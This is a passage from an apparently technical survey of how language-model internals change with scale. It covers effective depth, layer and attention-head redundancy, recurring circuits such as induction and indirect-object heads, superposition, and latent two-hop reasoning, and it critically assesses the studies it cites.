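| Qwen2.5 32B | 64 | 46 (0.73) | 58 (0.92) | 60 (0.95) |

The share stays roughly constant when measured by cosine similarity. It rises with size on the logit-lens measures, but mostly between the 1.5B and 7B models, which have the same number of layers. From 7B to 32B, the number of layers more than doubles and the share barely changes. Adding layers therefore doesn't seem to change the share, but adding width might.

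Effective depth can grow even when its share of the total layers stays constant. By cosine similarity, the 32B model has 47 layers up to the transition, and the 1.5B model has 21. Hu and colleagues conclude that larger models repeat the same pattern over more layers, but the ratio alone isn't enough to establish this, because the 26 additional layers could be computing new things or doing the same computation in smaller steps.

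Models trained for long written reasoning did not use more depth. DeepSeek distilled R1 into the Qwen2.5 models by training them on R1's outputs. The distilled 32B model used a 0.67 share of its depth by cosine similarity, against 0.73 for the original Qwen2.5 model. Hu and colleagues infer that such models improve by reasoning over longer texts rather than by computing more within a pass.

They also warn that their measures are somewhat unstable. For the distilled 1.5B model, the logit-lens gap puts the transition at layer 1 on GSM8K but at layers 20 and 24 on two other benchmarks. Even in the well-behaved 32B model, two of the measures place the start of refinement 14 layers apart.

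### Mapping a small model onto a large one

Csordás and colleagues tested more directly whether a larger model's layers compute anything new. They used Qwen2.5 1.5B and 14B, which have 28 and 48 layers. For every pair of layers, one from each model, they trained a linear map to estimate the large model's residual stream from the small model's. They scored each map by its relative error, which is the length of the difference between the estimate and the true vector, divided by the length of the true vector.

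Layers of the 1.5B and 14B models matched best at the same relative depth, so layer 14 of the small model's 28 corresponded roughly to layer 24 of the large model's 48. This is what we would expect if the large model were a stretched-out copy of the small one. If it instead did everything the small model does and then continued, its first 28 layers would match the small model's one to one, and its last 20 would have no good counterpart.

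The diagonal is good evidence that a larger model isn't just a small one with extra layers added at the end. It is weaker evidence that the large model computes nothing new. Both models start from the same tokens and predict over the same vocabulary, so their first layers should resemble each other, and so should their last layers. If the residual stream changes gradually in between, a diagonal will appear even when the large model has features the small one lacks.

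Relative error is also insensitive to small features. Suppose a map already misses 25 percent of the squared length of the large model's stream, and a new feature accounts for another 1 percent. Missing this feature as well raises the relative error only from 0.50 to 0.51, even if the feature determines the answer to some questions. A linear map can also make the opposite error and extract information that the small model carries but never uses.

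*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) avoids part of this problem by testing predictions instead of vector lengths. It describes running one model up to an intermediate layer, converting the residual stream with a linear map, and finishing the computation in another model of the same family. The stitched models predicted the next token nearly as well as the originals, but those that started in the smaller model didn't fully match the larger one. This shortfall might arise because the smaller model lacks some of the larger one's features, or because the two models arrange the same information differently.

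*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) also maps small models onto large ones, but it pairs layers at similar relative depth from the start, so it can't independently check the diagonal. The evidence for the diagonal still comes from a single pair of models, partly because training the maps took 80 days of GPU time.

### Why loss might fall as one over depth

Liu and colleagues distinguish three ways layers could divide the work. In compositional assembly, each layer builds more abstract features out of those below it. In procedural assembly, the layers approximate a smooth path from input to output in a series of steps, and adding layers makes each step smaller. In ensemble averaging, many layers compute similar but imperfect versions of the same transformation, and their errors partly cancel.

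Under compositional assembly, simple inputs should need fewer layers, so their residual streams should stop changing early. Liu and colleagues measured the angle by which each layer of Pythia-410M turned the stream across two million tokens. For 99.6 percent of the tokens, the middle layers all turned it by similarly small angles. The other 0.4 percent stopped changing early, but the ones the researchers inspected were just the first tokens of documents.

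Larger Pythia models rotated the residual stream less per layer. The average angle in the middle layers was roughly inversely proportional to depth, so doubling the number of layers halved the angle per layer and left the total about the same. This is the most direct evidence that deeper models take smaller steps.

In the models that Liu and colleagues examined, successive updates pointed in largely unrelated directions, which suggests averaging. A smooth path would also produce small updates, but each would point in nearly the same direction as the last. Averaging leads to a scaling law if the layers' errors are independent. With k layers, each makes about 1/k of the total correction, with an error of about the same size. The sum of k independent errors is only about √k times as large as one of them, so the total error is about 1/√k. Near its minimum, loss grows with the square of the error,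 so it falls as 1/k.

For a smooth path, the same kind of reasoning predicts that loss falls as 1/k³ once training has converged. Liu and colleagues checked both predictions with toy networks of 6 to 48 layers trained to imitate a 128-layer network. The exponent approached 3 when all layers of the larger network were identical, which makes its path smooth, and stayed near 1 when its layers were random and unrelated.

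They then fitted a formula with separate terms for width and depth to 203 Chinchilla data points:

L = c_w / w^0.98 + c_k / k^1.2 + c_D / D^0.30 + L0

where w is the width, k is the number of layers, and D and L0 mean the same as in the standard loss law. The uncertainties are ±0.08 for the width exponent, ±0.3 for the depth exponent and ±0.01 for the data exponent. The formula misses the measured losses by 0.4 percent on average, after the researchers excluded the 40 points with the highest losses. Averaging's predicted depth exponent of 1 lies well within the uncertainty, and the smooth path's 3 lies far outside it.

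Suppose the depth term is proportional to 1/k and adds 0.10 nats to the loss of a 40-layer model. Adding 40 layers would lower the loss by 0.05 nats, and adding 80 more would lower it by only another 0.025. If the exponent were 1.2 instead of 1, each doubling of depth would remove 56 percent of the term instead of 50. In either case, the width term, the data term and L0 would not change.

Fahim and Karim disagree with Liu and colleagues about very deep networks. They estimate from 30 models, with 17 million to 7 billion parameters, that extra layers raise the loss beyond a critical depth proportional to width to the power 0.44. In Liu and colleagues' formula, extra layers never raise the loss, because the depth term only shrinks as layers are added. But a deep network could always match a shallower one of the same width if its extra layers added nothing. A rising loss therefore probably reflects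 the difficulty of training deep, narrow networks rather than a limit on what they can compute.

A law for the average loss also reveals very little about rare tokens. If a deeper model solved a type of problem that no shallower model could, and this improved the loss by 5 nats on one token in 10,000, the average loss would fall by 0.0005 nats. At a total loss of 2.5 nats, the formula's typical error is about 0.01 nats, or 20 times that improvement. Averaging could therefore describe nearly all of what the layers do to ordinary text, while the exceptions account for much of what people notice as new abilities.

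Liu and colleagues allow that composition may still occur on a coarser scale. They gave Pythia-12B a prompt that places the Space Needle in the downtown of an unnamed city and should be completed with "Seattle". They corrupted the tower's name so that the model failed, then restored one hidden state at a time. Restoring states in either of two groups of layers recovered the answer. The lower group assembled what the model had learned about the Space Needle, and the higher group extracted the city. The higher group depends on the lower one, but the layers within each group may be averaging. If so, adding layers would mostly enlarge existing groups.

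### How much layers and heads depend on each other

If layers only averaged independent attempts, removing one would hardly change what the others write. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, measured this dependence exactly. Let g_j(h) be what layer j adds to a stream h. For a layer i below it, the joint part is

g_j(h + g_i(h)) − g_j(h)

This is zero if layer j writes the same thing whether or not layer i has run. For larger groups, Kim and Lim subtract everything that smaller subsets of the group account for, which leaves only the computation that needs all the layers together. They divide the size of this remainder by the size of the last layer's actual update.

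They applied this to groups of two to six adjacent layers in seven models, five of them from the Pythia family. In Pythia-6.9B, the figure rose over training from 0.30 to 0.54 for pairs and from 0.02 to 1.40 for groups of six. The figure can exceed 1 because it isn't a share of the update. In all 35 comparisons, removing the joint part did more damage than removing a random vector of the same length. For groups of three in Pythia-6.9B, removing the joint part multiplied perplexity, the exponential of the loss, by 809, while removing the random vector multiplied it by 2. The difference was much smaller in Amber-7B, where the factors were 1.8 and 1.05.

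The layers of a trained model therefore depend on each other far more than independent attempts would. But a layer that corrects the errors of the layer below also depends on it, so dependence doesn't prove that the layers compose new features. The dependence also doesn't clearly grow with model size. In the fully trained Pythia models, the figure for pairs was 0.69 with 16 layers, about 0.60 with 24 and about 0.55 with 32. Smaller steps would produce this decline, although the figures for the untrained models were already in the same order. The figure for groups of six had no steady trend.

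Redundancy can also be measured between attention heads. *Effective Does Not Mean Useful* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines functional substitutability as the share of the damage from removing one head that can be repaired by rescaling the output of another head in the same layer. If removing a head shifts the model's predictions by 0.010 and the best rescaling of another head reduces the shift to 0.006, the substitutability is 0.4.

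In Qwen2.5, the best available substitute for a head averaged 0.27 at 1.5 billion parameters and 0.44 at 14 billion. The average also rose, from 0.16 to 0.27, when Chen and colleagues allowed only two candidates per head, so the increase isn't due only to larger models having more heads to choose from. Scaling therefore appears to add, among other things, alternative ways of doing what other heads already do.

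Width may increase the substitutability of attention heads more than depth does. Chen and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models and found that widening one from 768 to 1,152 raised substitutability from 0.213 to 0.252, while deepening it from 12 to 18 layers raised it only to 0.215. Deepening also reduced the loss more per added parameter than widening did. This seems to contradict the view that layers are redundant, but the test compares only heads within a layer, so it would not detect whether layer 18 repeated the work of layer 17.

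Studies that treat the layers as a dynamical system track how a disturbance changes from layer to layer. *Transformer Dynamics* displaced the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B partway through a forward pass. When the displacement was in the lower layers, the following layers moved the stream back towards its original region. After displacements in higher layers, the stream moved in a regular way but did not return.

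Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, followed up by computing each layer's Jacobian, the matrix that describes how a small change in the layer's input stream changes its output. Multiplying these matrices gives the effect of a small change at the first layer's input on the last layer's output. In Llama 3.1 8B, the effective number of directions in which a change could reach the last layer's output was about 7, out of 4,096. In OLMo 3 7B, it was about 326 before training and 42 afterwards, so training produces much of this narrowing. These measurements apply to small changes around particular texts, and they don't mean that a model can use only seven concepts.

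In *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026) compared models of different sizes, which neither of those studies did. They pushed the residual stream of GPT-2 models along directions associated with properties such as toxicity or irony, one layer at a time, and measured the effect at the top layer. They then used a linear model with only 32 dimensions to predict which layers would be most sensitive. The rank correlation between prediction and measurement was 0.77 for the smallest GPT-2, 0.81 for the medium one and 0.995 for the large one.

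GPT-2-large has a width of 1,280, against 768 for the smallest model. The 32 dimensions therefore cover a smaller part of its stream, yet they predict its response better. By this measure, the dynamics across layers become simpler as models grow. The experiment varied only the stream at the last token and held the rest of the text fixed, which leaves out most of what attention does. It also covered only three models from 2019, the largest with 774 million parameters.

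## Do small and large models learn the same circuits and representations?

Effective depth describes whole layers, so it can't show whether two models solve a problem in the same way. To check, researchers pick a narrow task, identify the attention heads that carry it out in one model, and look for heads with the same functions in other models. They usually test a head by ablating it, which means replacing its output with zeros or an average and measuring how much worse the model does.

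### Two well-known circuits

An induction head continues a pattern from earlier in the text. For example, it can help a model predict "Okonkwo" after "Professor Okonkwo opened the letter. Professor". If each word is one token, a previous-token head in an early layer attends from "Okonkwo" to the position before it and records in the residual stream at "Okonkwo" that the preceding token was "Professor". In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Professor" computes a query that matches positions preceded by "Professor", so it attends to "Okonkwo" and raises that token's logit. This takes at least two layers, because the induction head depends on what the previous-token head wrote. The mechanism also works on random strings, so researchers can test it on text that the model can't have memorised.

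The indirect-object circuit completes sentences such as "When Ana and Tom reached the station, Tom handed a ticket to", where the next word should be "Ana". Wang and colleagues first described it in GPT-2 small. At the second "Tom", duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that the name has already occurred. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) move this information to the last position, where it makes the name-mover heads attend less to "Tom". The name-mover heads then attend to "Ana" and copy it into the prediction. In the Pythia models, copy-suppression heads also lower the logit of the repeated name.

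### The same algorithm in different heads

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues followed such circuits through the training of the Pythia models, using 154 checkpoints of each model over 300 billion tokens. They tested behaviour in models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and extracted circuits from those with up to 2.8 billion. Besides the indirect-object task, the models had to choose a pronoun that fits a name, make a verb agree with its subject, and complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The researchers defined a circuit as the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80 percent of the model's performance when they disrupted all the others.

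Abilities appeared after similar amounts of training in Pythia models of every size. Induction heads formed in most models soon after 2 billion tokens, and name-mover heads formed between 2 and 8 billion. Beyond a certain size, larger models didn't learn the tasks any sooner, and the 6.9B and 12B models learned the indirect-object task at about the same pace as the 160M model. Tigges and colleagues suggest that models learn common patterns first, and each pattern is equally common for every Pythia model because they all train on the same data.

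The heads themselves changed while the model's performance stayed stable. In Pythia-160M, one head became a name-mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. Towards the end of training, the main head for continuing sequences such as "Thursday, Friday" lost that role just as another head took it on.

To check whether the algorithm also stayed the same, Tigges and colleagues worked out the indirect-object circuit at the end of training and measured how much each step depended on the expected heads. For the final step, they divided the damage from disabling the name-mover and copy-suppression heads by the damage from disabling every head that could contribute. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, this share stayed above 70 percent, and the shares for the earlier steps were generally above 50 percent. The one clear difference was that the 160M model's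 circuit lacked the duplicate-token heads found in the larger models' circuits.

Larger models also used more components for the same task. The correlation between model size and circuit size ranged from 0.6 to 0.9 across the four tasks. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that attention heads in larger Qwen2.5 models can more easily replace each other.

This is good evidence that a larger model can keep a smaller one's algorithm, but the choice of tasks favoured that result. Tigges and colleagues picked tasks that small models can learn, and all models except the 70M one were about equally good at them, so the comparison doesn't cover the abilities that the larger models gained from their size. With a share of 50 percent, other mechanisms could also contribute substantially alongside the expected one.

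### Variation between models of the same size

To attribute a difference between two circuits to scale, we need to know how much circuits vary when scale is held constant. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) trained a 51-million-parameter model six times on children's stories, changing only the random seed. Some of the texts contained a secret code that the model had to produce again later in the text, and all six models learned to retrieve it.

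One of the six models did so with four heads in its first layer. Ablating those four cut accuracy from 0.84 to 0.15, while ablating four others in the same layer made no difference. In the other five models, Xu's method identified heads in the last three of the eight layers. When Xu examined one of these five more closely, it relied on both its late heads and the same four first-layer heads. It was also more accurate than the first model when the question came much later than the code, at up to 0.66 against 0.33. The random seed alone can therefore determine which heads and layers a model uses and how well it generalises.

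Xu also looked for induction circuits in larger models by selecting heads that attended to the right position at least 50 times as strongly as they would if attention were spread evenly. In the main comparison, the circuits had 3 to 11 heads:

- 3 to 6 of 144 heads in a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model, depending on the threshold;
- 11 of 384 in Pythia 410M;
- 3 of 128 in Pythia 1B;
- 3 of 256 in OLMo 1B, an open model from another developer;
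- 4 of 256 in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that activates about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters per token.

Ablating these induction heads nearly eliminated correct completions on random strings. Ablating the previous-token heads in the three 1B-class models had the same effect, which confirms that the induction heads depend on them. But the models did poorly on this test even before ablation. Pythia 1B gave the right token 4 percent of the time, and when Xu ablated random sets of heads as a control, its accuracy ranged from 0.65 to 36 percent.

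*Architecture, Not Scale* gives very different counts. It removed heads in order of importance until 80 percent of the model's performance was gone:

| Model | Indirect object | Induction | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 5 | over 20 | 135 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

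Pythia 160M failed the induction test even with all its heads, so its entry in that column means little. *Architecture, Not Scale* needed 22 heads to break induction in Pythia 1.4B, whereas Xu needed three in Pythia 1B. The metric probably explains much of this gap. Xu counted how often the model ranked the right token first, and that count can drop to zero while the token is still far more likely than chance. *Architecture, Not Scale* measured the loss, which would still reflect that advantage. The size of a circuit therefore depends on how researchers measure it, and comparisons across model sizes make sense only within one method.

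*Architecture, Not Scale* reports that models from its two families differ far more from each other than models of different sizes within the same family. Qwen2.5 does show one abrupt change with size, which the paper calls a phase transition. The most important attention head for the indirect-object task is in layer 23 of the 0.5B model but in layer 0, the first layer, of the 1.5B and 7B models. Ablating all the heads in layer 0 reduced factual recall by 36 percent in the 0.5B model and by more than 90 percent in the two larger models.

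A simpler explanation is that these models depend on their first layer for almost everything. A head in layer 0 reads only the token embeddings, so it can't perform the later steps of a circuit. The study's controls don't rule this out because they ablated heads in other layers. In OLMo 1B, Xu found that ablating random heads in the same layers as the suspected circuit, mostly the first, reduced performance on a sequence-continuation task by an average of 57 percentage points.

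*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) compared how Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE solve the indirect-object task. Ablating previous-token heads cut Pythia's accuracy from 90 to 8 percent but raised the accuracy of the other two models. OLMo depended most on S-inhibition heads, and OLMoE on name-mover heads. Across four tasks and three models, no two task-model pairs relied on the same type of head to a similar degree.

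These three models activate about the same number of parameters per token, yet they differ more in how they solve the task than the models Tigges and colleagues compared across a 17-fold range of sizes, probably because of training data and architecture. The two studies' results for Pythia also seem to conflict, since Pythia 1B's accuracy improved slightly when Xu ablated its five strongest name-mover candidates. However, Xu selected heads by where they attend, while Tigges and colleagues also required that a head affect the output. A head can attend to the right name without contributing much to the answer.

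### Two ways to track shuffled objects

The circuits discussed so far perform fairly simple tasks. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) studied a harder one, tracking the order of three or five objects as they are repeatedly rearranged. They fine-tuned models on sequences of 100 rearrangements to predict the order after each one. Across sizes and architectures, the models nearly always learned one of two mechanisms.

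The associative algorithm is the merging tree that combines 1,024 card swaps in ten levels. After layer l, each position holds the combined effect of the last 2^l rearrangements.

The parity-associative algorithm first computes the parity of the combined rearrangement. Any rearrangement can be built from swaps of two objects, and its parity is whether the number of swaps needed is even or odd, which is always the same for a given rearrangement. The combined parity depends only on how many odd rearrangements the sequence contains, which a model can count in a few layers at any length. For five objects, knowing the parity rules out 60 of the 120 possible orders, and the model then uses a merging tree to choose among the remaining 60.

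Li and colleagues distinguished the two mechanisms with several tests. In one, they took two sequences that differed only in the first rearrangement, ran the model on the altered one, and restored the original activations at one layer from the start of the text up to some position. A merging tree carries information about the first rearrangement about twice as far with each layer, so the stretch they had to restore to recover the original answer should roughly double from one layer to the next, and it did. They also trained linear probes to read the current order from the activations, and the share of positions where the probes worked grew roughly exponentially with depth. In parity-associative models, they could use probes to detect whether the total rearrangement was even or odd in much earlier layers, and some attention heads focused specifically on odd rearrangements.

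Li and colleagues found no sign of the pattern that a model would produce if it updated the order one step at a time. At least when training targets this task directly, this result partly answers the worry that trained models never find the efficient construction. Which mechanism a model learns matters, because associative models generally stayed accurate on longer sequences.

Size had little influence on whether a model learned the associative algorithm or the parity version. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two. Pythia models already trained on general text usually learned the associative algorithm, while those starting from random weights usually learned the parity version. Even the order of the training examples could change which one a model learned. Pretrained Pythia models consistently switched to the parity version when Li and colleagues began by training them to predict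 only whether the total was even or odd.

All these models were trained on the task itself. In the published version of the paper, Li and colleagues add what they call preliminary evidence of the same mechanisms when the prompt states the rearrangements in words, such as an instruction to swap two positions. It is still unknown whether models use these mechanisms in ordinary text. With written reasoning switched off, the commercial models that Dai and Fan tested lost track after a handful of swaps, so any such mechanism in them works only for short sequences.

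### Why wider networks can look alike inside

Two models can encode concepts in similar ways even if different attention heads perform the computation. Theory gives a reason to expect similar encodings when networks differ only in width, but this depends on the parameterisation, which is the rule for setting the size of initial weights and training updates at each width.

A neuron in a layer of width n adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a weight. With random initial weights, the terms partly cancel, so the sum grows only as √n. A training update shifts the weights in directions that match the inputs, so its effect on the sum grows as n. Without a correction, updates become too large in very wide networks. If the learning rate is made small enough to prevent this, the hidden features hardly change during training.

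*Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020) proposed the maximal update parameterisation, or µP, which rescales each layer's initial weights and updates so that training changes every layer as much as possible without making activations or logits explode. Neurons in a wide layer then behave like independent draws from a distribution that is the same at every width. Widening the layer is a bit like polling more people from the same population, which makes the result more precise without changing the value it converges to.

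*Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (Vyas, Atanasov et al., 2023) compared networks of different widths, both image classifiers and transformers. As width increased, the networks converged in which inputs they represented as similar, and the transformers converged in where their heads attended. Loss curves also matched early in training, but on language the narrower networks gradually fell behind. A transformer needed a width of about 4,000 to match the widest networks through one pass over Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

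The loss can keep falling while representations look alike because measures of overall similarity, like the relative error of the maps between Qwen2.5 models, are barely affected by small features that matter for rare predictions. Vyas and colleagues found that narrow networks do worse partly because of random variation from the initial weights, which shrinks in inverse proportion to width and which averaging several networks can remove. But an ensemble of narrow networks still did worse than a single wide one, so widening does more than reduce this variation, even when the internal patterns barely seem to change.

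This consistency isn't guaranteed in real model families. It disappears under some other parameterisations, and *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) notes that the standard parameterisation, rather than µP, remains dominant in practice. Vyas and colleagues kept the number of attention heads fixed and made each head wider, whereas developers usually add heads and layers as they scale a model. Their experiments can't show whether the added heads would take on new roles.

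### More features in the same format

A residual stream of width m has only m mutually perpendicular directions, but a model can store far more than m features if their directions overlap slightly. This is called superposition. A later layer reads a feature by measuring how far the stream points in that feature's direction, and every overlapping feature that is active adds a small error. The errors stay manageable as long as only a few features are active at once.

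The squared cosine similarity of two random directions in m dimensions averages 1/m, so their typical overlap is about 1/32 at a width of 1,024 and 1/64 at a width of 4,096. A wider model can therefore store the same features with less interference, or more features with the same interference, while still representing each feature as a direction.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) connects this geometry to the loss. The error from an overlap grows with its square, so if interference among well-represented features dominates the loss, the loss should fall as 1/m. In the paper's toy model, about m²/2 of the most important features get well-separated directions, while the rest share a narrow range of angles. Doubling the width then quadruples the number of well-separated features. If the crowded features dominate instead, the loss depends on how common they are. When the frequency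 of the i-th feature falls as 1/i^α, with α greater than 1, the loss falls as

1 / m^(2(α − 1))

With α = 1.25, for example, it falls only as 1/√m.

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites a fit to open models in which loss was inversely proportional to width raised to the power 0.91 ± 0.04. This exponent is close to the predicted value of 1 and to the 0.98 that Liu and colleagues obtained from the Chinchilla runs. The survey notes that the analysis treated tokens as the features and examined only the output matrix, so it doesn't identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network. The similarity between the exponents is also weak evidence, because other mechanisms could produce the same exponent.

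If the theory is right, a larger model can clearly represent a rare concept that a smaller model blurs with others. That would be a new representation in the ordinary sense, although the format would be the same.

### Does reasoning change shape with size?

Anderson (2026), in *The Geometry of Thought*, argues for a more dramatic change. He had Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 70B write out reasoning on legal, scientific, programming and mathematical problems, and recorded the final layer's activations at the last prompt token and every generated token. The global dimension in the table is the number of perpendicular directions needed to capture 95 percent of the variation between prompts. Alignment measures how consistently the activations shift in the same direction from the start of a response to its end, with a maximum of 1. The last column divides the global dimension by the typical dimension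 within a single response. Arrows run from the 8B to the 70B model.

| Domain | Prompts | Global dimension | Change in alignment | Global/local ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 5,000 | 501 → 274 | +0.22 | 9.82 → 0.98 |
| Science | 500 | 237 → 235 | +0.15 | 4.65 → 1.03 |
| Code | 164 | 115 → 92 | +0.18 | 1.12 → 1.10 |
| Mathematics | 7,473 | 501 → 501 | −0.01 | 9.82 → 9.82 |

Anderson concludes that as models scale, legal reasoning "crystallises", code separates into distinct clusters, and science and mathematics stay "liquid", with their geometry unchanged.

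Anderson computed the global dimension from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so it describes how the model represents the questions and can't support a claim about reasoning. The number of prompts also limits the dimension, since 164 programming problems can vary in at most 163 directions. Science did change, because its alignment rose and its ratio fell by more than three quarters.

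A bigger problem is that some of the dimensions in the table may be limits set by the program rather than measurements. The value 501 occurs three times. Dividing the global dimension by the ratio gives a local dimension of 51 for law, science and mathematics in the 8B model, and for mathematics in the 70B model. A program that computed only 500 global or 50 local directions, and never reached the 95 percent threshold, could return exactly these values. If so, the true dimension for mathematics is unknown at both sizes, and the matching values are not evidence that it stayed the same. The drop for law would be real and possibly larger than reported. But the fall in its ratio, which Anderson interprets as the representation untangling, would come largely from the local dimension rising from a capped 51 to about 280.

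Anderson also reports that successive steps between the final layer's activations at neighbouring tokens had a cosine similarity of about −0.4 in every domain and at both model sizes, and suggests that this zigzag is a basic property of transformers. However, activations drawn independently from one distribution would give an average similarity of about −0.5. For three successive activations h0, h1 and h2, the steps are h1 − h0 and h2 − h1, so h1 appears in them with opposite signs, which is enough to make the similarity negative. The result may show little more than that activations at neighbouring tokens are only weakly related.

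Even if all the measurements were sound, they would compare only two models, from different releases. Anderson acknowledges that two sizes can't distinguish a sudden transition from a gradual one, and that the datasets differ in more than their subject.

*Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* reports a much cleaner test on a much smaller scale. Farrugia-Roberts generated sequences of the letters A, B and C from a hidden Markov model with three states. Such a model moves at random between states an observer can't see and emits a letter at each move. The best possible predictor tracks how probable each state is given the letters so far. Those three probabilities sum to one, so they correspond to a point in a triangle, and the points for all possible sequences form a fractal.

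Earlier work showed that small transformers trained on such sequences encode these points in their activations. Farrugia-Roberts trained 16 transformers with about 142,000 parameters each and measured how accurately a linear probe could recover the points throughout training. The probe's error and the excess prediction loss both fell smoothly, roughly as power laws, over 10 million training steps.

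In a single run of 100 million steps, the probe's error eventually rose again and began to level off. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that a finite network can't represent the ideal probabilities exactly, so training can pass close to the ideal pattern before settling on a nearby one. Representation and performance are only correlated here, and all the models were the same size. The experiment is therefore evidence that more training gradually refines the representation, but it doesn't show whether more parameters would have the same effect.

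### What larger models could still hide

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, a thousand times as many as the largest Pythia model in which Tigges and colleagues extracted circuits. The largest model in *Architecture, Not Scale* has 7 billion parameters, and the largest in Anderson's comparison has 70 billion. In 2023, Lieberum and colleagues applied circuit analysis to Chinchilla, which also has 70 billion parameters. According to *Architecture, Not Scale*, the standard techniques still worked, but the researchers only partly understood what the components they found did.

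The choice of tasks may matter even more than the size limit. If a 160-million-parameter model can complete a sentence about Ana and Tom, finding its circuit in a larger model reveals little about how the larger model does things the small one can't. A better test would use a task that only the larger models in a family can solve, and check whether their circuits recombine heads that the smaller models also have or depend on heads with no counterpart in them. Tigges and colleagues thought it very possible that such tasks would show different trends, because they allow a wider range of solutions.

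## Does scale bring multi-step reasoning that is never written out?

One task that may separate larger models from smaller ones is immediately answering a question that chains two facts. To complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", a model must work out that the singer is Stevie Wonder, whom the prompt doesn't name, and then recall that his mother is Lula. Researchers call this a two-hop question and Stevie Wonder its bridge entity. A model that combines the two facts without writing down the first answer is doing latent reasoning.

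These questions test how a model uses its layers. A model can store both facts and still fail to combine them, because it has to find the first answer before it reaches the layers that store the second fact. Suppose layers 10 to 20 store the fact about Stevie Wonder's mother. If his name appears in the residual stream at layer 8, those layers can use it. If it appears at layer 25, they have already run, and the model needs a second copy of the fact in a later layer. The one-hop question "The mother of Stevie Wonder is" avoids this problem because the name is in the prompt.

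### Hopping too late

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tested the two hops separately in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. For the first hop, they changed a phrase in the prompt, for example from "the singer of 'Thriller'" to "the singer of 'Superstition'", and used the logit lens to check whether the change made "Stevie" more likely at the end of the phrase. In the 7B model it did so in 71 percent of cases at the best layer, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. This percentage rose with model size.

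To test the second hop, they strengthened the internal signal for the bridge entity and checked whether the model's prediction moved closer to its prediction for the one-hop question. It did in about 60 percent of cases, and model size made little difference. Both measures record only the direction of a change, so they can't show how often a model answered correctly. But they suggested that larger models were better at finding the bridge entity but not at using it.

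Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) offered an explanation in *Hopping Too Late*. They used Patchscopes, a method that inserts a vector from one prompt into another so that the model describes what the vector represents. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the bridge entity first became readable at layer 9 on average when the model answered correctly, and at layer 12 when it could recall both facts but failed to combine them. In Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers, the averages were 27 and 29. The delay was tiny in some of the six models they tested, and absent in two.

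They then took a vector from a later layer and inserted it at an earlier layer in the same position, so that the model processed it through the middle layers again. In up to 66 percent of the failures, this produced the correct answer for at least one pair of layers. Because any successful pair was enough, this figure is closer to an upper limit than an estimate of how many failures lateness explains.

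The 8B and 70B models both find the bridge entity roughly 30 percent of the way through their layers, which leaves about 23 layers in the 8B model and about 53 in the 70B model. If a larger model also stores its facts at the same relative depths, as a stretched-out copy of a smaller one would, the additional layers won't help it.

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed why the second copy of a fact can be missing. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on invented facts. Every fact appeared by itself in the training data, but only some also appeared in two-hop questions. The model learned to answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had appeared in other two-hop questions, even when the first fact had not. If the second fact had only appeared alone, accuracy stayed near chance throughout training.

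The lower layers found the bridge entity in both cases, so the failure occurred in the upper layers. When the model was trained on a fact by itself, the lower layers looked up the answer and the upper layers only had to convert it into an output token, which a linear map could do almost perfectly. Training therefore never required the upper layers to learn the fact.

Two remedies supported this diagnosis. Zhang and colleagues substantially improved accuracy by training the upper layers on the missing facts, represented as internal vectors. Sharing weights between the lower four layers and the upper four also worked, because both halves could then look up the same facts. Neither remedy added layers to the forward pass, so eight layers were enough for two hops once the upper layers could look up the facts they needed.

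### Size with the data held fixed

The Llama 2 results are measurements of internal signals in models that were already trained. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) compares accuracy under more controlled conditions. He trained 64 models from scratch, with 1.3, 3 or 8 billion parameters. Some were transformers, and others used designs that replace attention with a fixed-size memory. For the comparison across sizes, he trained each model on a trillion tokens of the same filtered web text.

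His two-hop test puts all the necessary facts in the prompt. Three sentences each give one person's birth year, such as "Ann was born in 1987". Three more each say that another person was born in the same year as one of the first three, such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann". The model then has to complete "Bob was born in the year of". Picking one of the three years at random would be right 33.3 percent of the time.

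When the prompt stated the person's birth year directly, every model scored between 99.1 and 100 percent. On the two-hop version, all but the 8B transformers scored within 5 points of chance. The 8B transformers reached about 50 percent, the score a model would get by solving a quarter of the questions and guessing the rest, or by always ruling out one of the three years. Most of this advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu mixed 500 tokens of unrelated text into the prompt.

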